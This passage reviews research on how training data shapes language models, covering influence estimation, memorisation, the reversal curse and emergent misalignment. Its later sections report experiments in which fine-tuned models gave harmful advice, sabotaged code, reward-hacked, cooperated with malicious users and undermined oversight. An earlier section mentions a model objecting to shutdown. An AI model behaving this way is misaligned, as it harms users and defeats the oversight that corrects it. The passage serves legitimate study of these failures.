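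Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, studied a simple classifier for pictures of clothing, small enough that they could compute different kinds of influence exactly. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step, then by the effect of slightly reweighting each example and letting the model settle at its new minimum. The two rankings were almost unrelated. The ranking also changed when they measured the model's raw score for a class instead of its loss. Two attribution methods can therefore give different rankings even when both are computed correctly.

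### Checking estimates by retraining

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the local response it approximates, but did not test how well that response matches real training. They used EK-FAC to look for the sources of an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue existing" in an article about coalition politics. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the answer but had similar themes, including a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

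A stricter test is to remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain, and compare the predicted loss on a test question with the actual one. Repeating this with many random subsets gives a correlation between predicted and actual losses. Ilyas and Engstrom designed a method called MAGIC to make this kind of prediction. It treats the training run as one long calculation, in which every update computes new parameters from the old ones and a batch of weighted examples. It works backwards through the updates from the finished model's behaviour, using the chain rule to add up the effect of each example's weight. The method doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

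On a small image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When the researchers fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. Different aims may explain some of that gap, since EK-FAC estimates a local response and MAGIC estimates the effect of repeating one run. MAGIC became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, for the same reason that the estimate failed in the example with three targets.

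Attributing a single answer this accurately takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for large sets of questions by measuring weighted combinations of the questions. The table shows the correlations for 500 questions after removing 1% of the data.

| Backward passes through training | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | Language model, 92 million parameters |
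|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact method) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the computation gives well under half of the accuracy. For language models, both studies also applied attribution only to fine-tuning, so the exact method has not yet explained an ability that a language model acquired in pretraining.

### Do the top-ranked texts contain the source of an ability?

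Predicting the effect of removing random data is different from finding the particular texts that taught a model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find such texts in cases where the answer was known. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentence they could find that had a certain grammatical pattern. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. Their largest models were the size of GPT-2 medium and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

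One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). The full model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs and the filtered model in 54%, where guessing gives 50%. So the model had learned the pattern mostly from the removed sentences. The researchers then examined the ten most influential training sentences for each test sentence that only the full model got right. At best, 51% of these training sentences contained the pattern. The share reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", even though an ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

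Many of the other top-ranked sentences were more loosely related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Counting only exact matches therefore understates how well influence functions work, although deciding afterwards what counts as related makes the test easier for them to pass.

Facts were harder to isolate than grammar. For each fact the full model knew, the team removed every sentence that mentioned both of its elements, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they removed every sentence that mentioned either element. In models trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the filtered text could still guess some answers from related facts or from how common each answer was. Even for the facts it lost, 66% of the most influential sentences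 mentioned only one element, and 19% mentioned both.

The team used one random seed, so some of these differences may be noise. But the results suggest that documents rated as influential may not be the sources of an ability. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data.

### Answers or procedures

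When a model solves a problem, it might be recalling a solution from its training text or applying a method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics (two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines or linear equations). They then used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the model's answer to each question.

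For the factual questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that did not rank near the top.

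The influential documents often showed how to do the task. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, as a formula or as code, appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different, which suggests that the models had learned a method. This correlation was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so shared wording is unlikely to explain it.

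The sample is a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside it, but think this is unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers. The analysis also left out the attention layers and the fine-tuning data. In a separate experiment, they removed influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples. They could not do this for pretraining. The evidence that these models used procedures is good by the standards of a correlational study, but nobody has shown that a 35-billion-parameter model trained without the slope documents would fail to calculate slopes.

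Code was greatly overrepresented among the documents that most raised the probability of the model's answers to mathematical questions. It was also overrepresented among the documents that most lowered it. So the claim that code helps reasoning is true at best on average, because some code helps and some harms.

### Changing the data and training again

In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and others at Cohere trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on text with and without code. Adding code improved scores on reasoning tests in ordinary language by up to 8.2% relative to text alone. The same year, Jackson Petty and others found that a higher proportion of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that need structured output, but could reduce performance on tests of grammar and general knowledge. These experiments show that code can improve small models' abilities outside programming,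 but not which property of code is responsible.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) attributes the benefit of code to the way it builds large structures out of smaller ones. One can test this idea with text that has such structure but no meaning, such as correctly nested brackets. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training models first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved their later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Different algorithms helped with different skills, but since the sequences contained no facts about the world, the benefit must have come from their structure.

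In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and others filtered text related to biological weapons out of a corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tests. The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the subject. Filtering was far harder to undo than safety training applied afterwards. But it did not remove the ability to work with such knowledge, since the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

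This result seems to conflict with Sindlinger's experiment, in which removing facts had little effect. The results may differ because the teams removed different amounts of text. A model trained without any sentences about Warsaw being in Poland can still learn a lot from sentences about other capitals, but removing a whole technical subject also removes most of the related text that the model could have learned from instead.

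Pretraining text can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that act well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment is good evidence that such text changes the behaviour of models this size. It is harder to say how much ordinary writing about AI affects commercial models, which go through much more extensive post-training.

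### Why developers still choose mixtures by trial

Developers of a large model must decide how much of its training text should be code, web pages, books, mathematics and so on. With ten sources, and each source's share a multiple of 10%, there are 92,378 possible mixtures. Developers can afford to try only a few of them on full-size models, so they compare mixtures on small models and hope that the ranking is the same at full size.

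In 2025, Ian Magnusson and others at the Allen Institute for AI measured how often comparisons between small models identify the better training corpus for larger ones. For their project, DataDecide, they trained models on 25 corpora at a range of sizes up to one billion parameters, with three random seeds. When they compared two corpora using models with 150 million parameters, the better corpus was also better at one billion about 80% of the time. Fitting scaling laws to several small sizes gave no better decisions for the same compute. Replacing all-or-nothing scores with the probability the model assigned to the right answer improved the decisions, as one would expect from the work on emergence.

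A success rate of 80% is useful, but a billion parameters is still small. Small models' scores can't be used to compare two corpora on an ability that the models learn from neither. Du's smaller models, for example, all scored close to chance on MMLU, so their accuracy could not have shown which corpus would be better for it.

The effects of different sources also interact. Suppose two collections of worked mathematics overlap heavily, so that adding either one raises a test score by 5 points and adding both raises it by 6. Removing one from the full corpus then lowers the score by only 1 point, which makes each look almost useless. If instead one collection teaches formulas, the other teaches arithmetic, and the test requires both, removing either one lowers the score by all 6 points. A collection's effect therefore depends on what else is in the corpus, and no single number describes it.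 Developers can also train on only a limited number of tokens, so the effect of adding code depends on what it replaces.

Data attribution, which estimates how training examples influenced a model, might eventually reduce the guesswork. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that influenced a model most in the past may not be the best ones to show it next. A page that taught a model how to calculate slopes is of little further use once the model can do this. The paper proposes judging attribution methods by whether they improve pretraining decisions when given the same compute as simpler ways of choosing data.

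A theory could replace some of these trials if it could predict, from a description of the data, what a model would learn. Simon and colleagues want their proposed theory to provide tools for designing datasets, but such tools would need a compact description of the data, which nobody yet has. Developers usually sort text by source, language, subject and estimated quality, but these labels leave out properties that affect what a model learns. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tian Qin and others in which the complexity of sentences in the training data determined whether models learned superficial shortcuts or rules based on sentence structure. They also cite several studies in which models could combine concepts reliably only if the concepts had appeared in varied contexts. Two corpora with the same proportions of news, fiction and code could still differ in sentence complexity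 and in how varied the contexts are for each concept.

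## How facts are memorised, stored and recalled

Varied contexts also help a model learn a single fact in a usable form. For example, a model might be trained on a short biography of an invented person, Anya Forger, that includes her date of birth. *Verbatim memorisation* means the model can continue the biography word for word. Knowing the fact means it can also answer "When was Anya born?", a question that does not appear in the biography. Using the fact means applying it to a new problem, such as working out whether Anya is older than someone else.

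Models can recite a text without being able to answer questions about it. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies, fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. When each biography had one fixed wording, the models answered about 10% of the questions correctly, although they had memorised the text. When each biography appeared in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, they answered over 95% correctly. In follow-up experiments, models that could give a birth date struggled to classify the month as odd or even unless they wrote the month first.

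### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can hold. They trained models on biographies of invented people and drew each person's details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers. Specifying one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and specifying all five details takes about 47 bits. From a model's loss, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored to predict the details as well as it did. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

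Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from text without facts. They trained models with up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token carried 11 bits because it was one of 2,048 equally likely options. As with random labels, the models could do better than guessing only by memorising. The researchers added strings until the total memorised bits stopped rising. Storing each parameter in 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

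The table applies these figures to a model with 7 billion parameters, which is an extrapolation, especially for the random strings.

| Training data | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, 100 exposures each | 1 | 7 billion bits | the details of 150 million people |
| Facts, 1,000 exposures each | 2 | 14 billion bits | the details of 300 million people |
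| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 36 million strings, or 2.3 billion tokens |

The two studies counted different things. The biography models also had to learn English sentences and how to find a person's details from a name, and the figure of 2 bits leaves out the parameters used for this. Morris's models had only strings to store and were usually trained on them for longer. With a million updates of 2,048 strings each, a model went through a set of 16,000 strings about 128,000 times. Neither study separates the effects of these differences. Both figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data.

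Even the higher figure is tiny compared with a modern corpus. If the 7-billion-parameter model trains on 5 trillion tokens, it has room for 0.005 bits per token. With a loss of 2 nats per token, it would need another 2.9 bits per token to reproduce the corpus exactly, so it can memorise less than 0.2% of the information it cannot predict.

Ordinary text also makes storage less efficient. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed each useful token with seven tokens of junk, the model's capacity for facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Their suggestion that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks therefore applies to very favourable conditions. It also depends on their guess that these sources, which total 20.5 billion words, contain less than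 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and others that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Where a model keeps its facts

In 2023, Mor Geva and others traced how language models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found roughly this sequence:

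1. In the early layers, the model adds many facts about Beats Music to the list of numbers at the end of the name. The feed-forward layers, which revise each token's list separately, do most of this.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads use it to pick out the matching fact, "Apple", from the list at the name.

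Transformers can store facts without feed-forward layers, although many researchers concluded that models store facts in those layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models without them, the models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Feed-forward layers may still be where a standard transformer usually stores facts.

Memorised passages don't seem to be stored in a separate part of the model. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Jing Huang and others transplanted internal states between models that had memorised a passage and models that had not. More than half of the transplants that produced memorised tokens relied only on parts that the model uses for ordinary prediction. This may be why attempts to make a model forget a passage often damage the rest of its performance.

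### Repetition and timing

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears more often in their training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the amount of training text a model could recite grew steadily with the logarithms of the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) showed that larger models need fewer exposures to memorise a text. But in an ordinary corpus, the text that people copy most often may also be the simplest, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or simplicity matters.

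In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how repetition affects memorisation by inserting texts into the training data at random. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and the larger models memorised texts after fewer copies.

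How much a model seems to have memorised depends on the test. In the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the training data measurably lowered the loss on that passage, but exact recitation improved only with 16 or more copies. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the model could fill in a missing detail almost every time if the prompt supplied most of the others. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

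The timing of the texts affected how much models with 1 billion parameters memorised. A model trained on them only in the first quarter of the run had forgotten them by the end, while inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout.

In 2024, Hoyeon Chang and others fed invented facts to partly trained OLMo models. The probability a model gave to a fact rose each time it trained on that fact, then faded. Suppose, for simplicity, that each encounter adds one unit of gain and that half of the total gain fades every 10,000 updates. A fact that comes up every 10,000 updates builds up to 2 units just after each encounter and never falls below 1. A fact that comes up every 50,000 updates falls to 0.03 between encounters, so repetition hardly helps. This would explain why a fixed number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, where they come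 up less often.

But models seem to retain some text after a single exposure. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) tracked passages that appeared once, early in the training of Pythia and another model, Amber. The models could reproduce a few of them nearly word for word. Some passages disappeared from the models' output at one checkpoint and came back at a later one, although the models had not been trained on them again. Adding small random numbers to the parameters could also bring these passages back, but this did not work for passages the model had never been trained on.

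It is less clear that the models learned these passages from one exposure. The team excluded near-copies, but their printed examples include a standard notice from a chat channel's bot and a website disclaimer. A model could partly reconstruct both from similar texts, and Huang's study found that apparent cases of memorisation after one exposure are often such reconstructions. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), which sorts memorised text into types, also finds that repetition alone cannot explain why the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model memorised more and more during training.

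### Is there a peak early in training?

Biderman and colleagues say models are most "absorbent" about 10 to 20% of the way through training. This is surprising because a model has more unused capacity before then. They suggest that very early in training a model may not know enough about language to encode a passage, while later it has less room left.

The cited evidence is indirect. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested *membership inference*, or guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. At each Pythia checkpoint, they compared texts from the latest 100 updates with texts the model had never seen. Their guesses were close to chance at first, improved rapidly over the next few thousand updates, then slowly got worse. One pass through the Pythia corpus takes about 100,000 updates, so by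 this description the peak would come within the first 10% of the pass. A slightly lower loss on recent text doesn't mean the model can recite it or has learned its facts.

By the end of training, there is little signal to measure. In most of the tests by Duan and colleagues, membership inference attacks barely beat chance, and *CheckMIABench* (2026) finds no attack significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Chang's study measured learning more directly and found that models did not get significantly better at acquiring facts with more pretraining. The early peak is plausible, but establishing it would require inserting the same texts at many points in a training run and measuring recall after equal delays.

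### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

A developer may want to know before a large training run whether the model will memorise a particular password or medical record. In 2023, Stella Biderman and others tried to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise, using smaller Pythia models and early checkpoints of the large one. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

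If a smaller model had memorised a passage, the large model usually had too. But the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had memorised only about a fifth of the passages that the large model had, and the model with 6.9 billion parameters still missed about a fifth of them. The missed passages are the main concern for privacy, because testing a smaller model would not reveal that the large one memorises them.

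The misses would be expected if smaller models need more repetition to memorise a passage. If a small model needs 30 copies and a large one needs 10, the small model can't be used to predict memorisation of passages that appear between 10 and 29 times. Early checkpoints were better predictors, but they cannot have memorised text that comes later in the run, and the Hubble results suggest that late text is the most likely to stay memorised. All-or-nothing scoring also makes memorisation harder to predict, as it does for abilities. If passages are memorised at some checkpoints and not at others, as in the study of latent memories, it may be impossible to predict fully which ones the final model will have memorised.

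Researchers have since made progress on easier versions of the problem, such as predicting memorisation during fine-tuning. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorisation becomes predictable around update 10,000 and most predictable soon afterwards, which suggests the mechanisms behind it form early. But even when the dataset and its order are fixed, researchers still have to train a large model to find out which passages it will memorise.

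### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and others found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". They made up facts that paired an invented name with a description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description did.

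| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was given a description it had seen only after the name, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, so exact-match scoring alone does not explain the failure. Varied wording did not help either, because every version put the name before the description.

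The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This test is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training data named the parent first and how often it named the celebrity first.

It is difficult to say how far the newest commercial models share this failure to recall facts in reverse. Their developers may have trained them on facts stated in both orders. A model that reasons before answering can also identify an actor from his mother's name by listing famous actors and checking each one's mother, which would avoid the problem without removing it. Andrew Lampinen and others at Google DeepMind still found the failure in controlled tests in 2025, when they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash.

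One explanation is that the training loss measures prediction in only one direction. In a simple model that stores a separate score for every ordered pair of words, training on "A is B" raises the score of B after A but leaves the score of A after B unchanged. In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and others showed mathematically that one-layer transformers can develop the same asymmetry. This fits Geva's account of recall, in which the model looks up facts by the name that comes first, and the earlier finding that a passage's estimated influence falls almost to zero when its phrases come in the opposite order.

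Changing the training objective helps, as expected if this explanation is right. Olga Golovneva and others (2024) reduced the problem by also training on text with the word order reversed. LLaDA, a 2025 language model that learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, beat GPT-4o at recalling the line that comes before a given line of a poem.

Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025) think the problem has a more basic cause in how transformers represent concepts. They argue that a model represents Daphne differently when she is the subject of a sentence and when she is the answer, and fails to connect the two. Both explanations may be partly right. Training in both directions would work under either one, so its success doesn't show whether the two representations have merged.

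### Facts in the prompt

The same models have little trouble with a reversed fact when the original statement is in the prompt. Lampinen's team compared fine-tuning a model on a set of facts with putting the whole training set into the prompt. They used invented facts and nonsense words so that pretraining could not help, then asked questions that required reversals or simple logical deductions. Overall, the model generalised more flexibly from the prompt, but fine-tuning did allow some reversals when the facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge.

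Attention offers a simple explanation for why the order of the name and title matters less when the fact is in the prompt. If the prompt contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", followed by a question about who directed the film, an attention head can find the title and copy the nearby name. When the fact is only in the parameters, the model has to recall the name from the title alone.

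In later work, Lampinen and others proposed, more generally, that training stores information in a form that helps with the current task and leaves out uses that the task does not reward. When the original text is in the prompt, the model can work out what it needs once it sees the question. This would explain failures of deduction as well as reversals, but it does not predict which deductions a model can make from its parameters. In the 2025 study, the team improved fine-tuning by having the model write out inferences from the facts in its prompt, then adding these inferences to the training data. The method works by making the training data cover questions that would otherwise be new.

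These comparisons used fine-tuning, which might teach facts less well than pretraining. The Hubble models give some mixed evidence from pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model was better at recalling details from a name alone when it had seen biographies many times in different wordings than when it had seen exact copies. But a model trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals. On one reasoning test, models did worse on questions they had trained on than on new ones when the format differed from training.

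### The plateau before recall

In 2025, Nicolas Zucchet and others studied how small models learn facts from synthetic biographies. The models first learned what kind of answer to give. For instance, if a model predicts that a university comes next but assigns equal probability to 300 equally common ones, its loss on the name is ln 300, or about 5.7. The loss plateaued near this level, then fell as the model began to recall facts about individual people. The plateau lasted longer when the data included more people.

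During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer is needed. When the team gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model learned the facts sooner. This is good evidence that the lack of these patterns caused at least part of the delay. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, perhaps because a model can develop the patterns from a few people it sees often and then use them for everyone.

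As the models began to recall facts, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data. Fine-tuning them on facts about new people quickly damaged their recall of facts about the original people.

A large model might go through a plateau for each kind of fact, or through a single one early on, after which it learns new facts without delay. In Chang's experiments, the models had already trained on a great deal of text, and the probability they assigned to a new fact rose straight after each encounter, which suggests little or no delay late in training. But nobody has followed a large model from its first update to see when it starts to recall each kind of fact. The synthetic biographies also state every fact in a few fixed sentence patterns, whereas a web corpus may mention a birthplace once, in a text about something else. It isn't known how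 many such mentions a model needs before it can answer a direct question.

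## Why training on a narrow dataset can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset can change how it behaves on subjects the dataset never mentions. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions about money, marriage and boredom.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Jan Betley and others reported this effect in February 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* if it behaves harmfully or deceptively in ways its developers did not intend. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiment and adds new ones. In the original experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security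 flaw. On new programming requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

The researchers then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated about 20% of the answers misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In one such answer, the fine-tuned model told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The team had selected questions that might bring out such answers, so these figures do not describe ordinary use.

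Several control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not produce broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training. In the most informative control, models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training data had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content.

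Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated that control with GPT-4.1. After training on the teaching dataset, the model again showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. For GPT-4.1, at least, the harmless explanation had restricted the misalignment to certain contexts without preventing it.

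### A character that fits the examples

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on pretraining. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model may learn to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the model's tendency to imitate characters who would write such code, because this makes the training answers more probable and so lowers the loss. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model's answers change on other subjects too.

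A simplified calculation shows why training might produce a broad change rather than a narrow one. Suppose a model is unsure which of three characters is writing. An ordinary programmer leaves a security flaw in 5% of answers. A malicious character and a character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind each do so in 80%. Each flawed answer multiplies the model's weight on each character by that character's probability of writing a flawed answer, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 100%.

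| Flawed answers seen | Ordinary programmer | Malicious character | Saboteur in code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 84.9% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 67.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 89.0% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The malicious character and the saboteur fit the examples equally well, so more of this data would not change their relative probability. The malicious character remains ten times as probable as the saboteur only because it started that way, perhaps because such people are more common in books and on websites. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it, so the examples hardly change their probabilities. This matches the result of the teaching control on the standard questions.

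Gradient descent does not literally calculate the probabilities of characters. The real change is also less complete than in the table, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. Some direct evidence suggests that a narrow solution is harder to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to find one by varying the learning schedule, but no strong run matched the usual training loss while giving better-aligned answers to other questions. Soligo, Turner and others also argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task. This is a case of implicit bias, but classifying it that way does not let anyone predict which solution training will favour.

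The same reasoning applies to characters who are not malicious. In December 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it sometimes answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in an earlier century. The examples fit both a writer from the past and a modern writer who likes old bird books. Another of their datasets mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers all followed a distinctive format. When asked to use that format, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 sometimes claimed to be Hitler and gave misaligned answers, but otherwise behaved normally.

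### Evidence from inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into 2.1 million features, then searched for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most influential feature, which they call "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

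Adding this feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of fine-tuned models made them better behaved. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Training on data with only 5% bad examples made the feature more active, although the model still passed the misalignment test. The model started failing the test when the data contained about 25% bad health advice, or 75% insecure code.

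The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so it is unlikely to have taught the model a new character, which fits the idea that the character was already available. Personas such as a "bad boy" sometimes appeared in the model's written reasoning.

Turner, Soligo and others reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models in 2025, including one with 0.5 billion parameters. They compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. For each model, they calculated the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. These differences pointed in very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). This suggested that different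 datasets might strengthen the same general direction for misalignment.

That conclusion now looks too broad. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, note that all three datasets consist of requests for advice. They repeated the comparison on Olmo 3.1 and included insecure code. The medical direction had a similarity of 0.77 with the financial direction but −0.04 with the insecure-code direction. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%. At least in Olmo, the medical and insecure-code datasets lead to misalignment by different internal routes.

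Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, confirmed that single features can control misalignment in four other open models. Fine-tuning on bad advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned, and strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned. But only a fifth of the features they chose as likely causes had this effect, and the amount a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it could change behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of a single feature.

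Vetter's team also tested whether the pretraining text behind a feature could cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features they had identified, and found many about villains and domination. When they lightly edited these documents into answers and fine-tuned models on them, misalignment stayed below 5%, and the models often became incoherent. They also had another model write new questions and answers based on the documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers based on random documents.

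The subject matter contributes to the effect, but human-written text on the subject was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of assistant, which would require examples in which the assistant speaks as that character. The experiment cannot rule out that some property of model-written text matters instead.

### Cheating, and permission to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that a model became broadly misaligned after learning *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code in other tests, although nobody had rewarded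 it for either. It remained misaligned in some contexts even after further training on good behaviour.

The researchers greatly reduced this wider misalignment by changing the training prompt to say that cheating was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*. This resembles the teaching control, because when the prompt permits cheating, a model can cheat without imitating someone who breaks rules. The same behaviour therefore generalises differently depending on how the prompt describes it.

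Reward hacking sometimes has narrower effects. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to undermine human oversight.

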